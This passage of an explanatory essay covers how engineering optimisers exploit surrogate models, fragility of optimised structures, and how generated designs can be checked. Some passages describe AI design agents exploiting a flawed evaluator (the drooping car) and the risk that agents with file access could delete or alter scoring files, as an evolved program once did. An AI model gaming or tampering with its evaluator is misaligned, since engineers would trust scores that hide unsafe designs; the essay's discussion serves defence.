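The curse alone doesn't make the winner a bad design. If all 1,000 cars are equally good, the team merely expects too much of the one it chooses. With a safety limit, the same effect can be dangerous. Suppose the stress limit is 125 megapascals and the software tries 1,000 arms for the bracket, each with a true stress of 128. Its stress estimates have a 2 percent error. An arm passes if its estimate is at least 2.3 percent too low, which happens about 12 percent of the time. Roughly 120 arms pass, and all of them exceed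 the limit.

### How a search exploits a surrogate

The calculations so far give every design the same typical error, but real surrogates are more accurate for designs like those they were trained on. Suppose 900 designs resemble the training data and have a typical error of 1 percent, while 100 are unfamiliar and have a typical error of 10 percent. If all 1,000 are equally good, the highest-scoring familiar design will look about 3 percent better than it is, and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one about 25 percent better. An unfamiliar design would almost always score highest, even if the unfamiliar designs were really 10 percent worse. This outcome, in which a search settles on designs that score well only because the surrogate is wrong about them, is called surrogate exploitation.

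An optimiser that follows slopes can do worse than picking lucky candidates from a fixed list, because it can keep changing a design in whatever direction makes the prediction better. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, explain the problem with a short piece of algebra. For a single quantity, it is:

*(F − y)² = (S − y)² + 2(S − y)Δ + Δ²*

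Here *y* is the target, *S* is the surrogate's prediction, *F* is the true result and *Δ* is the difference *F − S*. The search can reduce only the first term on the right, because *Δ* is unknown during the search. Once the prediction matches the target, the first two terms are zero and the true squared miss is *Δ²*. If the target pressure and the surrogate's prediction are both 10 but the true pressure is 14, the search stops with an apparent miss of zero and a true squared miss of 16.

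Yang and colleagues tested this on a problem of fluid moving through a porous material, where the software had to find a material that would produce a given pattern of pressure. A gradient search that started from a random material ended with a relative error of 0.876, which makes the result useless. When the search could choose only materials that a generative model had learned to produce from realistic examples, the error was 0.023. On a version of the problem with two kinds of material, the error was 0.052 without the generative model and 0.011 with it, so how much the unrestricted search increases the error depends heavily on the problem.

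A good result on held-out test designs doesn't rule this out. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "optimization illusion" in the design of tiny inductors for radio chips. The surrogate is accurate on test designs and predicts that the chosen inductor will meet its target, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses. In the paper's illustration, the two curves have similar shapes, but their peaks are offset just enough for the design to miss its target. Test designs usually come from the same pool as the training designs, while a search can end far outside that pool. The average error on typical designs is therefore a poor guide to the error on the one design that somebody will build.

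### Airfoils and power converters

The airfoil tasks in ShapeBench show how the error can grow. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, predicts drag with an average error of 0.37 percent when air flows smoothly over the wing and 2 percent after the wing stalls. Fazliani and colleagues searched for the airfoil with the highest lift-to-drag ratio, then checked the best design with the simulator XFOIL. The ratios from NeuralFoil and XFOIL differed by about 9 percent. For some other airfoils the search had tried, the gap reached about 18 percent.

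Part of this growth comes from the objective. If the surrogate overestimates lift by 4 percent and underestimates drag by 5 percent, the lift-to-drag ratio is 9.5 percent too high. Fazliani and colleagues also note that NeuralFoil is least reliable at the edge of its region of confidence. On another airfoil task, where the objective was drag averaged over several flight conditions, its predictions for the best designs from all the optimisers were within 2.67 percent of XFOIL's. The same surrogate can therefore be accurate enough for one objective but not for another.

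The power-electronics test in EngiBench had a worse outcome. The task is to choose component values for a circuit that converts one DC voltage to another. The circuit has 5 switches, 4 diodes, 3 inductors and 6 capacitors. Felten and colleagues trained one surrogate for the voltage gain and another for the ripple, the unwanted fluctuation in the output. They then used NSGA-II with the surrogates to find a Pareto front. When they ran those circuits through the simulator NgSpice, the simulated results differed sharply from the predicted front. They repeated the experiment ten times, and a statistical test showed a mismatch every time.

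The researchers tuned the surrogates automatically and combined several networks. Similar models had matched the simulator's fronts in earlier work on turbomachinery. Felten and colleagues mostly blame the ripple, which varies smoothly for many circuits but jumps to extreme values for a few. An engineer who trusted the predicted front would have been choosing between trade-offs that didn't exist. The surrogate also saved little time, because one NgSpice run takes 0.66 seconds and 10,000 runs would take less than two hours.

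### The car with the drooping rear

In ShapeBench's car task, an optimiser changes 20 dimensions of a car to minimise its drag coefficient. Every optimiser produced cars with very low predicted drag, but they were visibly unrealistic, with rear ends that drooped towards the road. Fazliani and colleagues diagnosed one in detail, an estate car with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.065. The DrivAerStar surrogate that scored it was trained on 12,000 simulations of less extreme cars.

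The search had pushed 16 of the 20 dimensions to within 5 percent of the end of their permitted range. That is a warning sign, because few of the training cars will have had so many extreme dimensions at once. Yet the car passed all ten automatic checks of its feasibility and aerodynamics. The check for a plausible drag coefficient accepted any value from 0 to 1.5. Three geometry checks did raise warnings. A language model then reviewed the check results and pictures of the airflow, and rated the risk of surrogate exploitation as high.

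The surrogate may not be the only cause of the problem. The task had no constraint on ground clearance, which Fazliani and colleagues recommend adding. They describe cars with low clearance as aerodynamically favourable but physically implausible, so some of the predicted improvement may be real, even though the car would scrape the road.

The figures in the diagnosis suggest another gap in the specification, which may have let the search improve its score just by making the car smaller. The search chose the smallest permitted car, at 80 percent of normal size. A drag coefficient is the drag force divided by the pressure of the oncoming air and a reference area, and the calculation used 2.37 square metres, about right for a full-sized car. If the size setting shrinks height and width equally, the small car's frontal area is 36 percent smaller. Using that smaller area would raise the coefficient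 from 0.065 to about 0.10, which is still implausibly low.

A full simulation could show how much of the low drag was real, but ShapeBench can't run one for cars. The creators of the training data ran their 12,000 simulations under a restricted software licence and released only the results. So although the drooping car shows that an absurd design can score well, we can't tell from it how far wrong the surrogate was.

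It is also a 2026 example of AI agents finding a weakness in an engineering evaluator. The diagnosed car came from ShapeEvolve, which runs on language models. Optimisers without language models also produced drooping cars when optimising for the same score, so there is no reason to suspect the language models of deliberate cheating.

### Checking the finalists again

The most direct defence against a bad surrogate is to run the full simulation on the best designs before choosing one. The new scores won't include the surrogate errors that happened to favour those designs. In the example of 1,000 equally good cars, an accurate simulation of the winner would return a drag coefficient of about 0.300, and the apparent reduction in drag would disappear.

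In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) did this with 20 glider wings. Their surrogate had screened 16,384 wings, of which 2,998 met all the constraints and 198 of those lay on the Pareto front. The researchers chose the 20 wings before running any new simulations, so they couldn't replace one that did badly. They then simulated each wing at three speeds. All 60 results met the constraints, and in 58 of them every quantity fell within its predicted range.

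This result is good evidence that the surrogate matches Tornado, but weaker evidence that the wings would perform well, because the new simulations used the same program that had produced the training data. Tornado leaves out air friction and can't model a stall. If Tornado is wrong about a wing, a surrogate that copies it well will make the same error, and running Tornado again won't reveal it.

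Checking finalists can also take a lot of computing time. At 450 processor hours each, 20 of ShapeBench's delta wings would keep one processor core busy for about a year. And if the search has found only designs that exploit the surrogate's errors, every finalist may fail the full simulation, leaving the team without a usable design. The other defences are meant to prevent that by changing the search itself.

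### Penalizing unfamiliar designs

The remedy proposed in *The optimizer's curse* is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing the options. In the simplest version, the adjusted estimate is:

*m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)*

Here *m* is the average value of the candidates, *τ* is how much their true values vary and *σ* is the error of the score. Suppose the candidates' true drag savings average zero and vary by 3 percent. A familiar design with an error of 1 percent and a predicted saving of 5 percent gets an adjusted saving of 4.5 percent. An unfamiliar design with an error of 10 percent and a predicted saving of 25 percent gets only 2.1 percent, so it now ranks below the familiar one.

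The formula requires an estimate of how large each error is likely to be, and surrogates often estimate this poorly. Fath Lipaei and colleagues trained five networks and used the disagreement between them to set a range for each of 14 quantities. Each range was meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time, but all 14 did so together in only 17.5 percent of the test cases. The team then adjusted the ranges using 15,000 simulations held out of training, which raised the figure to 94.7 percent. For deliberately unusual cases, where reliable ranges matter most to a search, it was still only 73.8 percent.

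Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, instead penalized designs when the surrogate's confidence was low. They designed a small glider's wings and flight path together, using the surrogate NeuralFoil, which outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1. The penalty applied to any wing whose confidence score fell below 0.6 at speeds and angles the glider would meet in flight.

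They also ran the search without this requirement for a glider that had to land in a short distance. The predicted landing cost was 17 percent lower, but the confidence fell almost to zero and the airfoil's upper surface crossed its lower one. XFOIL failed at 92 percent of the flight conditions they checked, and the surrogate's median error at the rest was 13 percent. With the requirement, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5 percent.

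A penalty for unfamiliarity lowers the scores of real improvements as well as false ones. A new kind of wing that worked well would also receive a low confidence, since the surrogate's training data would have contained nothing like it. Engineers often use generative tools to find unusual designs, and the penalty makes the tools less likely to propose them.

### Limiting distance and updating the surrogate

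A search can also reject designs that differ too much from the training data. Fath Lipaei and colleagues measured the average distance from each wing and flight condition to the 20 most similar training examples. They rejected any wing whose average distance exceeded a fixed limit at any of the three speeds. They set the limit so that 95 percent of the held-back simulations would have met it. On its own, this limit would have excluded 18 percent of the 16,384 wings.

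A distance limit is simple to apply and doesn't depend on the surrogate's estimate of its own error. But distance is only a rough guide to that error. A surrogate can predict a distant design accurately if performance changes smoothly, but it can be wrong about a nearby one if performance jumps, as the ripple does in the power converter. The limit also excludes any excellent wings outside it.

If the best designs are likely to be unlike the surrogate's training data, the team can simulate some of them and retrain the surrogate on the results. Bayesian optimisation does this after every test. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, 2026) does it only when the search reaches a design that looks too unusual. Its surrogate was trained on 360 of the 450 simulated cars in the database, and the average error on test cars was 1.16 percent.

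When the search proposes a car, the program checks how far the car is from the centre of the training data. If it is further out than 60 percent of the training cars, the program runs a full simulation. It accepts the car if the predicted drag was within 2.5 percent of the simulated drag and the simulation shows less drag than the original car has. Otherwise, it simulates similar cars, trains the surrogate on the results and restarts the search. With this method, the researchers achieved drag reductions of about 4 to 10 percent, which full simulations confirmed. The false saving of 6.5 percent in the example with 1,000 equal cars falls within that range, so nobody could have distinguished a typical real saving from a false one without the simulations.

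The updates take a lot of computing. To handle one sedan that differed from the training cars, the team simulated 150 new variants, a third as many as in the original database. At ShapeBench's figure of 90 processor hours per car, that would take 13,500 processor hours. The program can also accept a car that looks familiar without simulating it during the search. The final simulations provided the missing check here, but a team that skipped them would be relying only on the car's distance from the training cars.

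### Adding the missing constraint

None of these defences helps if the specification is incomplete, so someone has to notice what is missing and add it. Even in a perfectly accurate simulator, the 20-metre lens, the toppling pole and any low car that really did have less drag would still have scored well.

A new constraint is often easy to add once someone has seen the problem. A minimum ground clearance takes one line, and it excludes the drooping cars without otherwise making the search more cautious. But each correction removes only the loophole people have found. Krcah's second score excluded towers but rewarded toppling poles. In another case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this, but the next result broke a different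 law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

A team can reduce the number of such rounds by stating more requirements before the search starts. Fan and colleagues use a language model to read design standards and engineering guidelines and list which parts of a car may change and by how much. A second model marks those regions on pictures of the car, and the search can alter only those regions. This turns some of what experienced engineers know into limits on every candidate. The method works only for requirements that somebody has written down, and a person still has to confirm that the software has translated them correctly.

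Even a complete specification can fail if the software can change the evaluator. In another GenProg experiment, programs earned points for producing output close to the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the scoring function gave a perfect score to that program and to the others in its population. AI agents that design parts can often access files and run commands, so they could do the same, by accident or otherwise. Keeping the evaluator where the design software can't change it protects against this. Berger and colleagues, for example, let their agents read the results of a stress analysis but not alter them.

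## Are optimised designs more fragile than ordinary ones?

The best design can be risky to build even when the engineer has listed every requirement and the evaluator is right on average. A search for the lightest part removes all the metal that the constraints don't require, and some of that metal may have protected against an unexpectedly heavy load, a slightly bent column or a lost bolt.

### Designs on the edge of a limit

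The lightest aluminium arm that met the stress limit was 7.75 mm thick, with a stress of exactly 125 megapascals. Engineers call a constraint active when the design only just meets it. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) notes that the best design usually lies on the boundary of the feasible designs. If it didn't, the software could usually remove a little more metal.

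If the real stress is equally likely to be above or below the prediction, the 7.75 mm arm exceeds its limit half the time. A part with three active constraints and independent errors would meet all three only one time in eight.

A small margin changes this a great deal. Suppose the real stress varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 percent. On a normal curve, 95 percent of values lie below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations, so a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit requires:

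*predicted stress × (1 + 1.645 × 0.05) ≤ 125*

The predicted stress can then be at most 115.5 megapascals, or 92 percent of the limit, so the arm has to be 8.06 mm thick and weighs 87 grams instead of 84. A 99.9 percent chance requires a thickness of 8.32 mm, which brings the weight to 90 grams. Using 4 percent more metal therefore cuts the risk from one in two to one in 20, and using 7 percent more cuts it to one in 1,000.

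Exceeding this limit doesn't break the arm, because the limit already includes a safety factor of 2. The stress would have to double before the metal yielded, which practically never happens with a 5 percent spread. With a 40 percent spread, as there might be for a load nobody has measured, it would happen about 0.6 percent of the time. The same safety factor can therefore leave very different risks. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) likewise argues that a safety factor alone ignores how the errors are distributed, so a search that relies on a badly chosen one can return an unreliable design.

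Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, studied limits without such a cushion. Working with Airbus, they optimized two telecommunications satellites that share a rocket. The objective was the number of years the first satellite could hold its position before its propellant ran out. Its two active constraints were the time it took to reach its orbit and the amount of propellant it needed. The researchers then varied 18 uncertain quantities, such as the efficiency of the thrusters, and compared several ways of allowing for them:

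| Method | Transfer takes too long | Needs too much propellant | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.43 years |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.7% | 16.4% | 20.08 years |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.5% | 1.9% | 19.74 years |
| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.41 years |
| Limit on the chance of failure | 0.0% | 0.3% | 20.09 years |

The last row is reliability-based optimisation. It replaces the constraint *g(x) ≤ 0* with:

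*P[g(x, u) > 0] ≤ ε*

Here *u* stands for the uncertain quantities and *ε* is the chance of failure the engineer accepts. It shortened the lifetime by four months, while the margin of three standard deviations shortened it by a year. Each round of the search took about 100 times as long.

The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Its design has nearly three standard deviations to spare on propellant and at least as much on transfer time, so it should also meet the limits in the third row. Yet the design lasts four months longer than the supposedly best one under those limits. Unless the uncertainties differ a lot between the two designs, the search with margins missed better designs, and a more thorough search might remove much of that advantage.

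### Tiny flaws and buckling

Small flaws can weaken some structures disproportionately, usually because of buckling, in which a slender part under compression suddenly bends sideways. Engineers call each pattern of bending a mode. A thin sheet stiffened with ribs has at least two modes. The whole panel can bow, or the sheet can wrinkle between the ribs.

Suppose the sheet would wrinkle at a load 20 percent higher than the load that bows the panel. The extra resistance to wrinkling is wasted, so a search moves metal from the sheet to the ribs until both happen at the same load. *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) describes the loads for several buckling modes converging in this way during topology optimisation.

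In the 1970s J. M. T. Thompson, a British specialist in structural stability, warned that such tuning is dangerous. A panel that buckles in only one mode may still carry its load. When two modes occur at the same load, they can reinforce each other, so that the panel loses strength as soon as it starts to bend. Every real panel is slightly bent to begin with, so it fails at a lower load than a perfect one would. Bushnell (1981), in *Buckling of Shells*, reports that specialists called this "one-hoss-shay" design, after a poem about a carriage whose parts all fail at once.

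The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had worked out in 1945 how quickly the strength falls. For a structure that is equally ready to buckle to either side and loses strength as it does so, his law is:

*P<sub>real</sub> / P<sub>perfect</sub> = 1 − S·θ<sub>0</sub><sup>2/3</sup>*

Here *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the size of the flaw and *S* is the structure's imperfection sensitivity. Even very small flaws matter because of the two-thirds power in Koiter's law. Making the flaw eight times smaller reduces the loss only to a quarter, not to an eighth as it would if the two were proportional.

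Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, applied the law to the simplest possible case, a single column. Their model is a rigid bar on a spring hinge that imitates metal, bending elastically at first and then yielding. They chose the column's width and the strength of its metal so that it would crush and buckle at the same load, exactly the load it had to carry. The slenderest column was 20 times as long as it was wide. If we leave out the way compression weakens the column against bending, their formula gives it an *S* of about 24. The table compares Koiter's law with the model's full equation on the same assumption:

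| Initial lean of a 1-metre column | Strength lost, Koiter's law | Strength lost, full equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 5% | 5% |
| 1 mm | 24% | 20% |
| 5 mm | 71% | 45% |
| 10 mm | 113% | 58% |

The law works only for very small flaws. For a 10 mm flaw, it predicts a loss greater than the column's entire strength. But the full equation still predicts a worrying loss, a fifth of the strength for a lean of one millimetre per metre. A column half as slender, tuned in the same way, loses about 14 percent. When Kouhia and colleagues searched for columns that were both cheap and insensitive to flaws, the resulting design always used the weakest metal they allowed, and so was thicker.

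### Does optimisation always make it worse?

Thompson's warning describes a common danger, but it does not hold for every optimised design. In *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007) agree that optimised structures often become more sensitive to imperfections, but they also present an optimised truss dome that is less sensitive than a non-optimal one. Bushnell wrote that recent calculations tended to support designs with coinciding modes, as long as the engineer allows for the greater sensitivity when choosing the dimensions. Such a design may lose more of its strength to flaws and still be the lightest one that carries the required load.

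Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, analysed another dome, which allows a direct comparison. They started with 24 equally thick struts and redistributed the same volume of material while simulating random errors in the dome's shape. Their method, robust optimisation, scores a design on a weighted combination of its average performance and the spread in that performance. The loads below are in the model's own units, and the last column is the average minus two standard deviations.

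| Dome | Average buckling load | Standard deviation | A bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal struts | 15,800 | 3,200 | 9,300 |
| Optimized for the average alone | 22,700 | 4,800 | 13,200 |
| Optimized for average and spread | 17,300 | 3,200 | 11,000 |

The dome optimized for the average alone has the largest spread, but it is the strongest of the three in a bad case. The compromise design would be stronger only in cases more than 3.4 standard deviations below average. A larger spread therefore doesn't make a design less safe if its average is high enough. But this search included the flaws when it computed the average, and a search that assumed a perfect dome might have produced a different design. *Optimization of Imperfection-Sensitive Structures* (1989) found that random errors in shape significantly changed the best design of a column on an elastic foundation.

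Thin shells are sensitive to flaws even when they haven't been optimised. *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (2024) describes tests in which spheres buckled at about 5 percent of the theoretical pressure, a figure that rose to 86 percent as the experimenters eliminated the severe defects. A flaw's shape matters as well as its size. Yang (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, shows that a slight change in the shape of a single dent can change which kind of instability occurs first, making the buckling load jump.

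Engineers have long handled this with a knockdown factor, a number below 1 by which they multiply the theoretical load. Bushnell describes one such method that researchers compared with tests on more than 250 cylinders, all of which held more than the design load. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* updates the agency's guidance for newer materials and structures. But these factors are based on decades of tests on cylinders, and nobody has a comparable record for a new bracket shape generated by a search algorithm.

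### Lost load paths

A bar that the stated loads don't need adds mass without adding strength, so a search removes it. Kanno (2016), in *Redundancy Optimization of Finite-Dimensional Structures*, contrasts the usual result with what happens when the truss has to survive damage. The classical method, which maximizes the load at which a truss collapses, tends to give a truss with just enough bars to stand, so losing one can bring it down. If the problem requires the truss to survive the loss of a bar, the best design has more bars than it needs while intact. In symbols, fail-safe optimisation is:

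*minimise, over designs x, the largest value of f(x, d) over all damage cases d*

Ambrozkiewicz and Kriegesmann (2020), in *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure*, measured the difference in simulation. They designed a cantilever from two overlapping parts joined by four bolts, letting the software place both the metal and the bolts. The ordinary search sent the whole load through two of the bolts. It put the other two where they wasted the least metal and left them idle. The researchers then ran the search again, this time minimizing the compliance after the worst loss of a single bolt. They repeated the comparison with a three-dimensional bracket bolted to a plate. The table gives compliances, so lower is stiffer, and the two problems use different scales:

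| Design | Intact | After the worst loss of one bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Cantilever, ordinary | 227 | 7,903 |
| Cantilever, fail-safe | 231 | 239 |
| Bracket, ordinary | 2.09 | 4.12 |
| Bracket, fail-safe | 2.78 | 3.75 |

The fail-safe cantilever is 2 percent less stiff than the ordinary one when intact and loses only another 3 percent when a bolt fails, whereas the ordinary one becomes 35 times as flexible. The trade-off is much worse for the bracket, whose fail-safe version is a third more compliant in normal use but performs 9 percent better after a failure. Protecting the bracket against the loss of two bolts more than doubles its normal compliance, to 4.35, but reduces the worst case from 25.1 to 6.9. The extra computing was modest, because four bolts give only four single failures or six pairs to analyze.

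The search also needed a minimum distance between the bolts. Without one, it would place pairs of bolts in the same spot, which is physically impossible but counts as perfect redundancy in the simulation.

Damage to the metal itself is harder to account for, because a hole or crack can appear anywhere. *A 140 line MATLAB code for topology optimization problems with probabilistic parameters* (2025) reduces the possibilities to a grid of 60 damaged patches. The resulting beam had an expected compliance (higher means less stiff) of 380 over those 60 cases but 491 over all possible positions, 29 percent higher. Part of the beam's apparent toughness was therefore specific to the 60 cases used to design it.

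### Loads that land somewhere else

A design can fit its stated load too closely in the same way. *Consequence-guided clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026) models two springs that share a fixed amount of material, each with a stiffness equal to the cube of its share. The forces on them are *θ*² and (1 − *θ*)², and the best share for the first spring is *θ*. An even split is best when the forces are equal, but if they turn out to be 0.04 and 0.64, its compliance is 3.3 times the best possible. The reverse mistake is worse, since a design specialized for forces of 0.04 and 0.64, with a fifth of the material in the first spring, has 7.9 times the best possible compliance when the forces are equal.

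Yang and Wang also optimized a cantilever for a load at the middle of its free end, then moved the load down by 15 percent of the beam's height. The compliance rose to about 2,000 times that of a beam designed for the new position. The load had landed on empty cells, and the figure is an artefact of the tiny stiffness that the simulation gives them. A real beam would have no metal there to push on. With a solid strip two cells wide along the loaded edge, the compliance was 4 percent higher than that of a beam designed for the new position.

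An engineer drawing by hand would probably have put a solid pad under the load without thinking about it, but a pad doesn't fix every such design. The researchers reconstructed 36 published design problems whose descriptions left some detail open, such as the exact position of a load or the width of a support. In 26 of them, the design for the most obvious reading was more than 5 percent worse than the best design for another plausible reading, or didn't fit that version of the problem at all. Adding a solid region around all the possible load points fixed only three.

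### What 3D printing adds

Many generated shapes are practical to make only with a 3D printer. Printed metal usually has a rough surface and small pores, and uneven cooling can leave stresses locked inside. Under repeated loading, cracks tend to start at pits and pores. A machinist can polish a plain bracket but can hardly reach the inside of a lattice. Small errors in stress also have a large effect on fatigue life. If a part's life falls with the fifth power of the stress, a common pattern in metals, 10 percent more stress shortens it by 38 percent.

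Evening out the stress, as a good search does, can make a part more vulnerable to pores. Suppose an ordinary bracket has one highly stressed corner, an optimized one has 50 equally stressed struts, and each of these places has a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous pore. The chance of at least one dangerous pore is 1 percent for the ordinary bracket and about 40 percent for the optimized one. The optimized bracket is therefore more likely to fail if it can't survive the loss of a strut.

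Christensen, Engqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Extremal Structures with Embedded Pre-Failure Indicators*, tested printed designs, though in an elastic resin and for buckling rather than fatigue. They optimized blocks filled with a fine lattice to withstand as much compression as possible before buckling. The results are multiples of a reference compression:

| Design | Coarse model used in the search | Detailed simulation | Printed block |
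|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on volume and stiffness | 2.07 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus a limit on local buckling | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.06 |

The design that scored better in the search performed far worse in the test. Stresses left by the printing had buckled its thin members before the block was loaded. Most of the shortfall arose because the coarse model couldn't represent buckling of single members, so this is partly an evaluator error. But the printed block also fell 29 percent short of the detailed simulation, whereas the sturdier one slightly exceeded it. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) reports that optimizing for stiffness or mass often produces thin members, and proposes thickening the vulnerable bars afterwards, which slightly increases the volume.

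Christensen and colleagues also designed two of their blocks so that one patch of the lattice would buckle early and harmlessly, warning people of a coming overload. In the more cautious version, the patch buckled at 37 percent of the compression that made the whole block fail. Adding the warning reduced the compression at failure from 2.06 to 1.82.

### The limits of designing for uncertainty

The remedies work, but each covers only the uncertainty that somebody has described, and using one alone can leave gaps. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) compares two versions of an L-shaped beam. The robust version, which had no limit on the chance of failure, had a 1.58 percent probability of failing its stress criterion. Adding a limit reduced this to 0.12 percent. The resulting beam had extra slanting bars near the inner corner and the load, and used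 8 percent more metal.

Computing time is often the bigger obstacle. Estimating a small failure probability by direct simulation takes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 runs for each design, and a search may visit hundreds of designs. Sapin and colleagues used only 40 runs per round, fitting a surrogate model to the results and sampling it 10,000 times. This makes the calculation practical, but the surrogate may introduce errors.

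Small failure probabilities also depend on the rare, extreme errors for which engineers have the least data. The arm's one-in-1,000 risk was based on a normal curve, and real loads may be extreme more often than that. A cap on the probability of failure also treats a stress 1 percent over the limit the same as one double the limit. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* therefore recommends measures that also account for how badly a design fails.

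*Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (2026) takes a simpler approach that needs no probabilities. It penalises places where a small change in the material would have a large effect on performance, such as a sharp inner corner or a thin neck that acts as a hinge. In its examples, the resulting designs spread the stress or bending over a wider region with only a moderate loss of performance. The method targets fragile details but doesn't estimate how likely the part is to fail.

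### Spare metal in human designs

An engineer who calculated that the arm had to be 7.75 mm thick might well order 10 mm plate, because a supplier had it in stock or because it felt safer. The real stress could then be 67 percent above the prediction before it reached the limit. That unplanned margin would also help against dangers nobody had listed, such as a person leaning on the bracket. This is an advantage of the human design, because a reliability-based search protects only against the errors in its model.

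That margin is unreliable, though. Extra thickness in the arm does nothing for a weak bolt, and nobody knows how much of it the next redesign will remove. People have also built many structures with too little margin. Bushnell describes a 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium that collapsed in 1972 when its owners first filled it, and more than 100 wine tanks that buckled in a California earthquake in 1980. Familiar criteria can also fail in an optimisation. *Topology optimization of shipboard components for Navy shock certification* (2026) tested a frame optimised for maximum stiffness under a static load representing the shock, a conventional way to set up the problem. Under the Navy's shock analysis, the frame's response exceeded the permitted level in all three directions, by a factor of 2.75 in the worst.

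Optimized designs are more fragile when the search treats loads, shapes and materials as exactly known. When the search accounts for uncertainty, it can put the metal where it protects best, and the dome shows that the result can be stronger than an ordinary design of the same volume even in a bad case. This difference doesn't show up when only masses are compared. The optimizer's 84-gram arm is 22 percent lighter than one cut from 10 mm plate, but both are plain rectangles, so the entire saving comes from a smaller safety margin. The published weight savings for the seat bracket and the A320 partition may also come partly from smaller margins, and measuring how much would require comparing the old and new parts at an equal chance of failure.

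## How can a generated design be checked before it is built?

A generated bracket has to carry the same load as one an engineer drew, so it seems natural to check both the same way. About 60 specialists took this view at a March 2025 NASA workshop on technologies for future space telescopes. *NASA Astrophysics Division Workshop Summary Report* (Crill and Siegler, 2025) calls validation the central challenge for AI-generated designs, but adds that the requirements are "no different from those applied to conventional, non-AI designs".

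This is a sound standard for the finished part, but the same check can give much less assurance when a generative tool supplies the designs.

Part of the reason is the number of designs a generator can propose. Crill and Siegler imagine a tool that proposes hundreds of lightweight trusses for a telescope, and surrogate models that narrow them down. Suppose a check passes every safe design and catches 99 percent of the unsafe ones. If engineers submit 100 designs and 10 are unsafe, about one in 900 of the designs that pass will be unsafe. If a generator submits 1,000 designs and 900 are unsafe, 9 unsafe designs will pass along with 100 safe ones, or about one in 12. A generated design that passes the same check is therefore about 75 times as likely to be unsafe.

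Better checks take longer, so a generator can produce designs faster than they can be checked. Tschand and colleagues found this problem throughout computer engineering, from software to chip layout. Generators keep getting faster, while the evaluators remain slow, expensive or incomplete.

The search has already used the simulation that engineers would normally use to check a design, and it tends to keep designs that score better in that simulation than they should. A check that catches 99 percent of unsafe designs drawn by people may catch far fewer after a search has optimized against it.

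### Why the final check should be independent

Two checks in a row let an unsafe design through with this probability:

*P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)*

Suppose an unsafe design has a 5 percent chance of passing the simulation used in the search. With a second check that also misses 5 percent of unsafe designs but makes unrelated errors, the chance of passing both is 0.25 percent. If half the unsafe designs that pass the first check also pass the second, the chance is 2.5 percent. Repeating the same simulation leaves the chance at 5 percent.

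Two checks are more independent when they share fewer possible errors. A finer mesh can expose errors caused by element size, but not a wrong load. A different simulation program can expose a bug in the first one, but the engineer will probably give both programs the same loads and supports. The new simulations of the 20 glider wings, for example, tested the surrogate but not the simulation program behind it. A second engineer who works out the loads from scratch can catch mistakes in the loads themselves.

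A second AI model is a less independent check on a design than it seems. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

The most reliable systems that Tschand and colleagues surveyed check the model's output with simulators, proof tools or formal verification programs, which can prove mathematically that a circuit obeys a stated rule, so they don't depend on the model being right. Engineers have adopted generative tools more where such checks exist than where the models are most capable.

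### Choosing a check for each task

Tan argues that no single check suits a whole engineering project. Tan's framework divides a project into units of work, such as writing a CAD program or deciding whether to trust a stress result, and assigns each unit to one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What lets a result through | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | A fixed program that checks every AI output | Accepted outputs obey the written rule, if the checker is correct |
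| Statistical gate | A score, with a cutoff set on samples whose right answers are known | The error rate among accepted outputs is below a target, with stated confidence |
| Human judgement | A named person with the authority to decide | That person made the decision, which may still be wrong |
| Established tool | The existing software, with no AI | No AI output replaced the tool's |
| No AI | People | No AI output contributed |

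The team considers these options in a set order. If an established tool does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the team keeps the tool. If AI can't help or isn't allowed, people do the work without it. If AI may advise but not supply the result, a person produces the result. The team looks for a gate only when AI may supply the result, and if no gate exists, a person has to accept or reject each draft.

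For a single design, a deterministic gate gives the firmest guarantee. If *S(x)* means that design *x* obeys the written rule, the guarantee is:

*the gate accepts x ⇒ S(x)*

A correct checker rejects any design that breaks the rules, however unreliable the generator is. A poor generator only wastes time, because its designs keep being rejected. The checker may also reject some good designs, which again only wastes time. The team decides beforehand what to do after a rejection, such as trying again or switching to manual work.

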